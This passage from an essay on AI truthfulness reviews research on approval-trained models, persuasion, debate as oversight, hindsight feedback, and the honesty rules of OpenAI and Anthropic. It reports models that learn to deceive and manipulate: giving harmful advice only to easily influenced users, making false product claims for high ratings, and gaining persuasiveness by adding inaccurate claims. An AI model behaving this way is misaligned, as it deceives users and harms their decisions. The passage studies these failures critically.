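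Models also learned to treat easily influenced users differently from others. The researchers made a small group of simulated users easy to influence, so that they would approve of advice that was bad for them. Even when this group was only 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize its members from what it knew about them. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everybody else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly showed no change, because they don't simulate users from that 2 percent.

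As with the lost walker, averaging over many askers protects against false answers only if they all get the same answer, and these models gave different people different answers. This is less of a problem with hired raters, because the model usually has no information about the individual rater and can learn only the tricks that work on most of them.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided which ones would be easy to influence and how they would respond. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn during training to identify such people if they exist and rate answers this way, but not how many there are.

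### When persuasion is the goal

Approval training rewards persuasion by accident, but some developers may seek it deliberately. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied models instructed to persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward a given position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. They also had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

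Most of the claims (81 percent) were rated more accurate than not, but changes that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing each reply with a reward model that predicts belief change (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, not the August 2024 one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
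| Training on examples of persuasive conversations (open models) | no clear change | +4.9 points |

The most effective instruction told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people 27 percent further than a plain instruction to be persuasive, and also did better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. But with this instruction, 62 percent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the others.

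Evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When they told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Nor did false claims seem to work better than true ones once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. People responded to the amount of apparent evidence, and the models produced more of it than they could get right. The researchers estimate that a chatbot built to be as persuasive as possible would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them false. The average chatbot in the experiments made between five and six, 16 percent of them false. The most persuasive chatbot would therefore make between six and seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average chatbot.

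A position on taxes or housing, unlike an answer in the reading task, is usually not true or false, so the experiments can't show whether people ended up with the wrong opinion, only that they reached their opinions with worse information. A listener has no time to check 22 claims in nine minutes, so a false claim persuades as well as a true one that sounds equally good. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed between 36 and 42 percent of the original change in opinion.

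More recent systems are even more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI out-persuaded ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. But Jones and colleagues, who had participants discuss reasoning questions with a model, found that arguing for the true answer gave models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. True and false answers were equally persuasive to people who weren't confident in their own answer. False answers were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the true one, and those people had less need to ask.

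### When an opponent answers

None of these persuaders had an opponent. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested what happens when a second model argues for the other side. They used questions from the same collection of reading passages as Wen and colleagues. The debating models could read the passages, but the judges could not.

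| What the judge had | Human judges right | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One model, arguing for an answer assigned to it | 78% | 54% |
| Two models, arguing for opposite answers | 88% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by having each one write several arguments and keeping the argument most likely to win over a judge. As the models became more persuasive, AI judges became less accurate with a single adviser, as the approval formula would predict, but more accurate with two debaters. Persuasiveness helped both debaters, but it helped the one defending the right answer more, because the story contained more evidence for it to use.

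The conditions were favorable. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked those that matched, and the judges had instructions to trust only those. The invented statistics about open-access journals would have reached the judges unmarked. Each question also had exactly two answers, every careful reader had agreed on one of them, and the two debaters were equally strong.

Later experiments tested which of these conditions matter. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, removed the hidden story. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser made no significant difference. So an opponent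 still helped people when there was no text to quote from, but their accuracy was only a little better than chance. AI judges gained much less, and in some settings they became less accurate.

An opponent also has to know more than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second say whether it agreed with the solution, and a third, weaker model judge. In three of five combinations of models, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than when it heard only the solver. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge mostly reported the critic's objection without checking it. A single objection was nearly as useful as a full exchange.

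Kenton and colleagues added a critic to the training and rewarded it whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at about 75 percent, about two points higher than without the critic. But this worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, its objections kept getting longer, and the judge, which tended to side with whoever wrote more, rejected almost everything.

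The formula explains why both outcomes are possible. The reward for being right is the gap between *h* and *f*, the shares of right and wrong answers that judges approve. If a critic exposes half of the wrong answers that would otherwise pass, *f* falls from 60 to 30 percent, and each extra percentage point of correct answers raises approval by 0.6 points instead of 0.3. If the critic can persuade the judge to reject right answers as easily as wrong ones, *h* and *f* fall together and being right does not raise the model's approval.

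Researchers could measure all this because they chose questions with known answers. The photographer's question about the street fair is harder to debate. One model could describe how similar stalls did and another could point out that his pictures are better, but neither can cite the day's sales before the fair opens.

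## Asking again later: ratings collected after the consequences are known

By the evening of the street fair, the photographer can judge the advice he got far better than he could when he clicked thumbs-up. James thought much the same of beliefs in general. In *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, just after saying that the true is expedient "in the long run and on the whole," he quotes a Danish thinker's remark that we live forwards but understand backwards. A belief may serve the people who hold it, and someone who knows what happened next may still see that it was false. This suggests that we could repair training on approval with hindsight feedback, which means asking for a rating only after the asker has lived with the answer.

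### A shop where the customer learns what he bought

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice is hard to justify. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated the consequences in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

In their main setting, a customer wants a television with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and a shop has three televisions. The shop's chatbot can see a list of each one's features, but the customer has to ask. The customer then buys one of the three or nothing. Liang and colleagues score the result by what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a television that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying one that has it scores the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 when a $1,438 set would have done scores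 0.77. They built similar settings for choosing restaurants and online courses.

A large language model played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two stores, made a purchase decision in each and picked the store that had served it better. The researchers used these preferences to train smaller models as chatbots.

When the customer chooses between stores straight after the conversations, false claims earn good ratings. Suppose the customer wants 8K resolution and none of the three televisions has it. The customer leaves disappointed if the chatbot admits this, but happy if it says that two of them do. The rating depends on how the customer expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just shaped that expectation.

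In the hindsight version, a simulation of what happens after the purchase shows the customer whether the television has the required feature. The customer chooses between the stores only after seeing this. The table gives the results for one of the chatbots, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| How the chatbot was trained | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
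| Hindsight ratings, large model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought a product without the feature they had insisted on. Yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Hindsight training made the average positive, but this is only a modest improvement over having no adviser, because a customer who ignored the chatbot and bought nothing would have scored 0.

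Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained each way. Each participant rated the service, learned whether the purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep the item or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
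| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

At first, people liked the more truthful chatbot about as much as the other one. Their first ratings of it also tracked how well they had done, whereas their first ratings of the other chatbot showed no significant connection with results. But nobody spent their own money, and participants learned the outcome from a message on a screen in a study that took about five minutes. Living with the wrong television for a month might lower the second rating further, or people might get used to it.

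The effects also spread beyond shopping, although both kinds of training used only shopping conversations. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model averaged 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the one trained on hindsight ratings 0.50.

### Which falsehoods come to light

Asking later restores only one of the four conditions, that results rather than opinions should measure the payoff. False product claims break that condition, and so do the wrong answers that deceived hurried judges, at least when a program later crashes. The other useful falsehoods break different conditions, and asking later helps much less with them.

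Some falsehoods do damage that the asker never notices. Liang and colleagues report an example from their own method, in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The $950 and $770 models both had them, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, because its racks were adjustable and the simulator had shown nothing about the other dishwashers. The researchers also tried a version that reveals everything, which they call oracle hindsight. False discouragement is even harder to catch. If the chatbot wrongly says that no television in the shop has 8K resolution, the customer goes home without one and never learns of the mistake. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information.

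Answers that help bring about what they predict look even better in retrospect. Of every ten climbers who are told they are certain to make the leap, eight survive and can report that the answer was right, but the two who die can't rate it. Likewise, when patients are denied radiotherapy because they are forecast to die soon, their early deaths seem to confirm the forecast.

A falsehood that gives lasting comfort also keeps its high rating the second time. The sister who believes that her brother was asleep will rate the answer as highly in ten years as she does today. The photographer's case is less clear. After the fair, he may be too annoyed about his losses to give any credit for the happy weeks beforehand, and then he will rate the truth higher. But if he counts those weeks, he will still rate the false praise higher.

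### Asking real users twice

Evidence from real users suggests that second ratings contain new information but miss many errors. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen et al., 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation, then asks again when something related happens. If someone discusses summer trips with a chatbot and later receives a booking confirmation by email, the extension asks whether the conversation influenced the booking and whether they would now rate it differently.

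Eight people used the extension for two weeks, which produced 182 conversations and 71 second ratings. Of the six qualities they rated, trust changed most clearly, and mostly downward. Participants put this down to checking other sources and looking again at their options, not just to the passage of time. The change in trust is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with six qualities, one result of that size could easily be chance. The researchers call the findings exploratory and did not train a model on them.

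Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had far more data but less control over it. They used AI classifiers to search conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users had acted on something the AI had encouraged. In one group of cases, people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it immediately, with complaints such as "it wasn't me." In another, people adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and acted on it by doing things like ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most people in this second group continued to hold the false belief.

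Conversations with signs that users regretted their actions had a much lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which users had taken on false beliefs had a higher share than average. These cases are rare, with signs of acting on a false belief in about 1 in 2,000 conversations. The classifiers also processed only one conversation at a time, so they missed anyone who realized their mistake later and never mentioned it. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if later ratings correct only the mistakes that people discover. Jones and colleagues, whose participants kept trusting consistently wrong models unless they saw the right answers, warn that in many areas of life nobody provides such feedback in time.

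Developers could measure results directly instead of asking users for a second rating. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) compared strategies for an AI health coach using records of past conversations. It estimated that, for two of four groups of users, having the coach always use its software tools would improve an objective score but lower satisfaction. Estimates from old records are weaker evidence than a trial, but they suggest that ratings and results can diverge for real users as well as simulated shoppers.

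### Where the long run ends

A developer who waits before collecting ratings has to choose how long to wait. James calls absolute truth an ideal vanishing point and says that meanwhile we have to live by "what truth we can get today" and be ready to call it false tomorrow. A person can keep revising a belief this way, but a developer has to assign a score at some point to train the model.

Liang and colleagues prove that a rating made with enough hindsight comes as close as one likes to a rating based on everything that follows, assuming later events count for less. If each day counts γ times as much as the one before, *N* days of hindsight leave out at most a share γ^(*N*+1) of everything that could matter. With γ = 0.99, a month leaves out up to 73 percent and a year up to 2.5 percent. But at that rate, a day one year from now counts only a fortieth as much as today, which is too little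 for a decision like choosing a career. If each *year* counts 5 percent less than the last, it takes almost 60 years to get the missing share down to 5 percent.

Most attempts to train on outcomes therefore measure them early. A tutor is meant to help students understand the material in a way that lasts for months. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) rewarded an AI tutor partly for remarks that led the student to get the next answer right. The trained tutor improved on that measure, but a broad hint can also produce a right answer without much learning, which is presumably why the researchers also scored the quality of the teaching. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) measured the student's success after the conversation, and acknowledges that a delayed test is needed to assess real learning. Both projects used simulated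 students. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field and found that AI tutors can improve human learning under the right conditions, but that there is much less evidence on whether students retain what they learn.

Companies can see for free whether people keep coming back, which is one long-run measure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would give an answer a "Love" reaction, partly because these reactions correlated with long-term use of the service. The researchers warn that this reward alone would mainly capture a positive tone, so they combine it with checks on factual accuracy and other qualities.

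People can also keep using a product while their lives get worse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. A survey can't rule out that people turned to the characters because their lives were already getting worse, but either way, a developer that rewarded continued use would count these people as successes. Only 439 participants, or 37 percent, answered the second survey, though the researchers adjusted for this statistically. Developers who collect delayed ratings would also lose respondents, and the people who stop replying may be the ones whose ratings would be most informative.

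### Which answer caused the outcome

Even if the photographer accurately reports how the fair went, his report may not show how much the chatbot's answer helped, because his sales also depended on the weather, the position of his stall and what his neighbors were selling. He may also have asked the chatbot about prices, frames and parking. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that a booking email does not show that the earlier conversation led to the booking. The difficulty of tracing a result to one cause is one reason the benefits of a belief can be harder to establish than its truth, as Russell thought.

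An A/B test partly deals with the problem. It can show which version works better on average, but not which of the photographer's four conversations helped him. It also needs many people. If one version raises the chance of a successful stall from 20 to 25 percent, detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards takes about 1,100 people for each version, or about 2,900 if only 37 percent of them reply later.

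The difference may also be too small to detect. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. According to Sharma and colleagues, that experiment and another randomized trial found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. People's lives evidently changed because of the answers, but not by enough for developers to judge from well-being scores which answers were good.

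In a simulation, developers can isolate the effect of one decision exactly. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) does this with simulated businesses run by AI agents. It restores a business to its state on a particular morning and has four versions of the agent continue from there, each facing the same random events. Any difference in the results then comes from the agents' choices. The photographer's Saturday can't be rerun this way, because nobody can reproduce the same weather and the same passersby.

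### Changing what the asker wants

In the shop experiments, the researchers set each customer's requirements, which stayed fixed. A chatbot in a real shop could persuade the customer that 8K resolution doesn't matter. That would be good advice if nobody could see the difference from the customer's sofa. But if the chatbot said so only to make a sale, the customer might still be content a month later and give the conversation the top rating.

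*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when an AI system can change the standards by which people judge it. In its example, Bob doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0 and that the system shows him this content every day. He rates it at −100 at first and at +100 once he has changed.

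| Days | Total, judged by Bob as he was at the start | Total, judged each day by Bob as he is that day | Total, judged by Bob as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |
| 10 | −1,000 | +800 | +1,000 |

When Bob rates each day as it comes, changing him gives a higher total only from the third day. A longer period leaves more days to make up for the initial −100. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for users who can change once and not change back. If the changed user would give higher ratings on average than the unchanged user ever could, then over a long enough period the highest-scoring policy is to change the user.

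The last column resembles a rating in hindsight. There the system is rewarded immediately for changing Bob, because the rating comes from the changed Bob, who no longer objects. Carroll and colleagues say that judging everything by the person's final standards gives a system "carte blanche" to influence them. It matters less here when developers ask than whether the person they ask still has the same standards.

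A longer scoring period can also remove a bad incentive. Clickbait gets clicks at first, but people learn to distrust the recommendations, so a system scored over several weeks would score lower for using it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer periods partly for this reason. Lengthening the period therefore helps when users come to resent the system's influence, but makes things worse if they come to welcome it.

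Judging by the person's original wishes is not a safe alternative. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, it would have an incentive to keep him one. In another of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to refuse her any unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. An assistant trained to satisfy the later Alice could learn to soothe her worries about her health, leaving her truly satisfied. An assistant that held her to her first request would override a decision she may have had good reasons to make.

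Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose standards should count and find faults in all of them. The most cautious allows the system to influence a person only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no system. Under that rule, the system would do nothing in Bob's case.

### What the simulator has to know

Simulated hindsight avoids the wait and can show the customer things that real life would not, such as the cheaper dishwasher. But the simulator needs accurate information about which dishwashers have adjustable racks. Liang and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to be perfect, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the simulated outcome. The results support this up to a point, since the chatbot's own small model was a less accurate simulator but still raised true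 utility to 0.12.

Keeping the simulator independent stops the chatbot from persuading it to give a good score, but the score can still be wrong. The photographer's real chance of selling well is 0.2, so renting the stall loses him 2 on average. Suppose the simulator puts the chance at 0.5. The simulated stall then earns him 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average, so encouraging him gets the chatbot a high rating on average. Training would then teach the chatbot the simulator's mistake. Liang and colleagues tested simulated customers against people in ten shopping scenarios, and the simulated preferences matched the majority's in all ten. That shows the simulator could predict how shoppers react to an outcome, but a list of features had already settled what the outcome was.

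Where such a list exists, developers could use it to mark the false claim about 8K resolution wrong before anybody buys a television. Simulating the purchase also measures how much the claim costs the customer, which a simple check would miss. To simulate the stall, developers would need to know its real chance of selling well, and they could then score the chatbot's forecast against that chance directly.

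## Rules that forbid helpful lies: usefulness as a choice among true answers

If developers know that the photographer's stall has a 0.2 chance of selling well, they can reject a rosier forecast before he hears it. That suggests another way to repair training on usefulness. The developers first settle which answers are true, and usefulness then decides only which true answer the asker gets and how the answerer words it. The rule is to give the most useful of the answers the system classifies as true.

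Using the symbols from the train example, let *T* be the set of answers the system takes to be true. The system gives the answer *a* in *T* with the highest payoff *U*(*a*, *s*), and never considers an answer it takes to be false, however high the payoff. *T* is never empty, because "I don't know" is true whenever the system doesn't know.

The late traveler may lose little if answers must come from *T*. *T* contains "11:10," but it also contains "11:10, and since you usually run five minutes late, plan to be there by 11:00." If she takes the advice, she arrives at 11:05 and saves the same $40 that the false time saved her. But knowing about the spare ten minutes can tempt her to use them up, and "11:00" keeps its advantage only for people who would do so.

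Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made an earlier proposal of this kind in *Truthful AI* (2021). They wanted society to hold AI systems to a stricter standard than people, and asked that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods," false statements that a system should have been able to recognize as too likely to be false. Their standard applied to a system's statements rather than its beliefs, because outsiders can check a statement without knowing what the system believes.

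### Where the standard of truth comes from

The rule requires a test of truth that doesn't depend on usefulness. If developers counted an answer as true when it worked for the asker, *T* would include "11:00" on the first night, and the rule would become the same reward it was meant to fix. The test has to come from the timetable, the nurses' notes, a program's full set of tests or, for probabilities, a record of how often such things happen. James's reply that a true belief needs a real object calls for a test like this, though his remark that an opinion can be true for the person who holds it does not.

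The test for truth also has to be a good one, because choosing the most useful answer that passes tends to pick out the test's mistakes. Suppose an answerer drafts ten replies, five true and five false, and a checker passes every true one and catches 80 percent of the false ones. Choosing at random among the replies that pass gives a false one about 15 percent of the time. But if the false replies score higher on usefulness, as praise does with the photographer, the answerer gives a false reply whenever at least one passes, which happens 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A checker that caught 99 percent would reduce this to about 5 percent. Choosing the most useful answer after a weak check on truth can therefore leave people worse informed than the checker's record suggests.

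A true answer isn't always useful, though. "The last train leaves after nine" and "the last train has four carriages" may both be true, but neither is enough to get the woman home. The rule therefore keeps the pragmatist idea that an answer should serve a purpose. F. C. S. Schiller, whose theory Stout attacked, held that people think for a purpose, and that a correct statement is no use to them if it has no bearing on that purpose. John Dewey, in *Logic* (1938), treated the propositions people use in an inquiry as tools, which can be pertinent or irrelevant, effective or ineffective. The rule leaves out his further claim that such propositions are neither true nor false.

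### Two published rulebooks

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describe how the companies want their models to behave. Neither states the rule in the form above, but both come close, since they rule out most falsehoods and ask the model to be as helpful as it can within that limit. Anthropic explains in the preface to its constitution that it wrote the document mainly for Claude to read and uses it in training. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people.

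OpenAI (2025) set out its rule against lying in the October 2025 version of the Spec. It has since updated the Spec twice, adding principles for teenage users and clarifying how models should handle false premises. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the rule on lying.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| White lies | None, even to make someone feel better | None, even about liking a gift |
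| Flattery | The facts in an answer stay the same whatever the user thinks | No empty validation, and no deliberate vagueness to placate people |
| Persuasion | The model doesn't try to win the user over, but will generally argue a side on request | Claude may change minds with evidence, good arguments and accurate appeals to emotion, but may not exploit psychological weaknesses |
| Withholding | Deliberately leaving out something that would materially change the user's understanding counts as lying | A weak duty to volunteer information and a stronger duty not to deceive |
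| The user's own interest | The model assumes that the user wants to learn and to know the truth, mentions any conflict with those goals, then respects the user's decision | Claude protects the user's ability to reason independently and discourages excessive dependence |

OpenAI and Anthropic both illustrate white lies with questions that have no comfortable answer. In OpenAI's Model Spec, a man who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. OpenAI rejects the reply that she surely will if he is truly sorry, and prefers telling him that nobody can predict this and offering to talk about rebuilding trust. In Anthropic's example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the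 time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared.

OpenAI also gives an example close to the photographer's, in which a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room at 10:30 at night. A good reply can praise the oddly specific details, but it should also mention that the poem doesn't follow the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. Praise alone breaks the rule, even if it is sincere.

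The companies differ most over who can lift the ban. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override, and a business that builds a product on an OpenAI model can give that instruction. In one example, a developer doesn't want users to know that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred may falsely reply that it isn't sure. OpenAI adds that a business that uses its models to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies. Anthropic allows a business to call Claude "Aria" and have it decline to say which company made the underlying model. But Claude must never directly deny being Claude, and no business may have it give users false information that could deceive them.

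OpenAI will also accept a lie to protect a secret. When a straight answer would reveal confidential or dangerous information, OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the information. A determined user can guess at a secret one word at a time and treat each refusal as a confirmation, so the model should answer as if it had never known the secret. Here OpenAI puts protecting the information above telling the truth, though it expects the situation to come up very rarely.

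Users may ask either company's models to make things up. OpenAI lets its models invent government statistics for a satirical article, because the user doesn't expect them to be real. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both speaker and listener know don't express the speaker's own view. This exception fits the rule because nobody takes the invented figures as an answer to a question.

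Both companies appeal to trust. OpenAI wants users to be able to count on truthfulness and to see any departure from it, so it doesn't want models to drift from the facts because of a conversation's mood. It adds that white lies can amount to flattery that works against the user's best interest. Anthropic puts more weight on scale, because Claude talks with so many people that a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. Anthropic also expects AI systems to become more capable than people, who will then depend on what the systems tell them and find it harder to check. It regards honesty as partly a matter of not deceiving oneself, so a model that habitually shades the truth for others may lose track of it.

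OpenAI's rule gives more freedom to the businesses that pay for its models. OpenAI defends that choice by saying it doesn't want to decide for everybody what is good for society. That is a fair reason to let a user ask for fiction, but a weaker reason to let Fred's developer decide what Fred's users believe, because those users haven't agreed to anything.

### True statements that mislead

Suppose a man asks about his chances with an illness that 30 percent of patients survive for five years. He can take a family trip now, which is worth 6 to him, or save it for his retirement in five years, when it will be worth 10 if he is alive. He can also start a tiring exercise program. The effort is a loss of 1 to him, but the program will be worth 10 if he is alive in five years, because he will still be able to walk well. He should postpone the trip only if his chance of surviving five years is above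 0.6, and he should exercise if it is above 0.1.

| What he hears | The chance he takes away | What he does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some people live for decades after this diagnosis, and treatments keep improving." | 65% | Postpones the trip, exercises | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| "Most people with this illness die within five years." | 5% | Takes the trip, skips the exercise | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| "About 30 people in 100 are alive after five years, and 70 are not." | 30% | Takes the trip, exercises | 6 + 2 = 8 |

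All three statements are true, so all three are in *T*. If only his decisions count, the plain figure has the highest payoff, as the proof about the lost walker suggests. But hope also feels better than knowing he has a 70 percent chance of dying. If that difference is worth more than 3 to him, the hopeful statement has the highest payoff, and the rule as stated requires the answerer to give it. He then holds a useful false belief, which a check on the truth of the statement can't detect.

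A gloomy truth can mislead just as badly. In 1982 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that he had a cancer with a median survival of eight months. In *The Median Isn't the Message* (1985), he explained that most people would take this to mean they would be dead in eight months, even though half of patients live longer and a few live much longer. Gould lived another twenty years.

Both companies have tried to close this gap. Anthropic forbids Claude to create false impressions through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. OpenAI's ban on lying by omission has much the same effect, since the 30 percent would materially change what the man understands. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should mention its own uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. This fits how decision thresholds work, since a chance of 35 percent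 instead of 30 would not affect the man's trip or his exercise, but a chance of 65 percent would.

Anthropic recognizes that someone with a difficult diagnosis may want to talk about it without hearing how likely a treatment is to work, and Claude can gently find out what they want to know. A patient who doesn't ask for the odds has chosen to go without them, but the man in the example asked, so this allowance doesn't justify giving him the hopeful statement.

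Applying the rule to the belief an answer produces, *b*(*a*), instead of to the sentence would let in some false sentences. The answerer would choose the most useful answer among those it expects to leave the asker with a true belief, which still excludes the hopeful statement. But suppose the man is a pessimist who halves every number he hears, so that he takes 30 percent to mean 15 and would take 60 percent to mean 30. Under this version of the rule, the answerer should tell him 60. This is the same method the adviser used when it exaggerated its confidence, and it fails in the same way once the man finds out.

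The safer version requires both that the system believe the sentence is true and that it not expect the sentence to leave the asker with a false belief about what they asked. For the pessimist, the answerer can give the true figure and add that it means nearly one patient in three, so planning for the next five years makes sense.

Even this version leaves hard cases. The grieving pet owner in Anthropic's example could easily hear the remark about hindsight as "there was nothing you could have done," which is false. Anthropic presents the remark as a way to choose what to emphasize without deceiving anyone, but it avoids deception only if the owner already knows that the illness was preventable or later learns it. An answerer that doesn't check has used selective emphasis in the way Anthropic forbids. No rule about sentences will settle such cases, because they depend on what the owner believed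 before asking.

### When a lie seems kinder

The hardest cases for the rule involve people who can't use the truth at all. Suppose a woman with dementia asks every evening when her husband, who died nine years ago, will be home. If she hears that he is dead, she grieves as though for the first time, and by the next evening she has forgotten. She has no decision to make, and no later event will correct her. Many caregivers would tell her that he is working late, and it is difficult to argue that they harm her.

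A rule that forbids only false sentences still allows a kind answer: "He isn't here this evening. How did you two meet?" The first sentence is true and the second is a question. But she will probably go on believing that he is coming home, so the answer looks like deception under the stricter version of the rule. Anthropic defines deception more narrowly, as trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. If the woman had said, while she was well, that she didn't want people to keep breaking the news to her, leaving her belief alone would not count as deception. An exception based on her wishes is much safer than one based on the answerer's estimate of what is good for her, because that estimate is what went wrong in training on approval.

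Emergencies give another argument for exceptions to the rule against helpful lies. If no honest advice can move the cautious walker, an adviser who truthfully tells him 0.7 leaves him to starve. Most people would exaggerate the number, and would think worse of an adviser who didn't.

Even people with strict codes against lying make some exceptions. The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, allows a harmless falsehood when a good joke needs it, provided the truth comes out within a few minutes. The time limit matters more than the joke because it ensures that the listener soon learns the truth and requires the speaker to be willing to own up.

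But kind lies do harm that a single conversation doesn't show. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people who ask how a relative died can truthfully be told that he was asleep. If the answerer never lies, those 60 can rely on what they hear. If it tells the other 40 the same thing, and people know that it does, all 100 get an assurance that is 60 percent likely to be true, which they could have assumed without asking. The lie therefore takes comfort away from the 60 people who were entitled to it. A company could avoid this only by keeping its policy secret, and both companies have published theirs.

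People who allow exceptions also assume that the benefit can't be had without the falsehood. Medical researchers have tested that assumption with placebos, which doctors long believed worked only if patients thought they were taking a drug. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Kaptchuk and colleagues gave people with irritable bowel syndrome a bottle of pills and told them that the pills contained no medicine but that placebos had helped patients in trials. After three weeks, 59 percent reported adequate relief, compared with 35 percent of those who saw the same staff but got no pills.

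In *Open-label placebo vs double-blind placebo for irritable bowel syndrome*, Lembo and colleagues (2021) studied 262 patients. Some knew that they were taking a placebo, some took one without knowing whether it was a placebo or peppermint oil, and some took nothing. On a 500-point symptom scale, these groups improved by about 91, 100 and 52 points respectively, so the open placebo gave most of the benefit of the blinded one. Patients in the second group were unsure what they were taking, and nobody had lied to them, so the trial doesn't show how well a confident falsehood would have worked.

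The effect is smaller across conditions. Fendel and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, reviewed 60 randomized trials and found an average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.39 for self-reported outcomes and only 0.09 for objective measurements. People who take a pill from a friendly researcher know that they are supposed to feel better, and some may say so out of politeness. Those in the comparison groups often know that they are missing out. So the trials support the modest claim that some of the relief people get from a placebo remains when they know it is a placebo.

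How far this applies to answers depends on where the comfort comes from. A pill isn't a statement about anything, so it can be labeled honestly without changing the routine of taking it. Encouragement may work partly in the same way. A climber can be steadied by hearing that he has an even chance and that climbers who commit fully do better than those who hesitate. But the sister's comfort depends on believing that her brother was asleep, so telling her that this is untrue would take the comfort away. Hers is one of the few cases in which the benefit depends on the falsehood, or at least on her not learning the truth.

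### Whether models say what they believe

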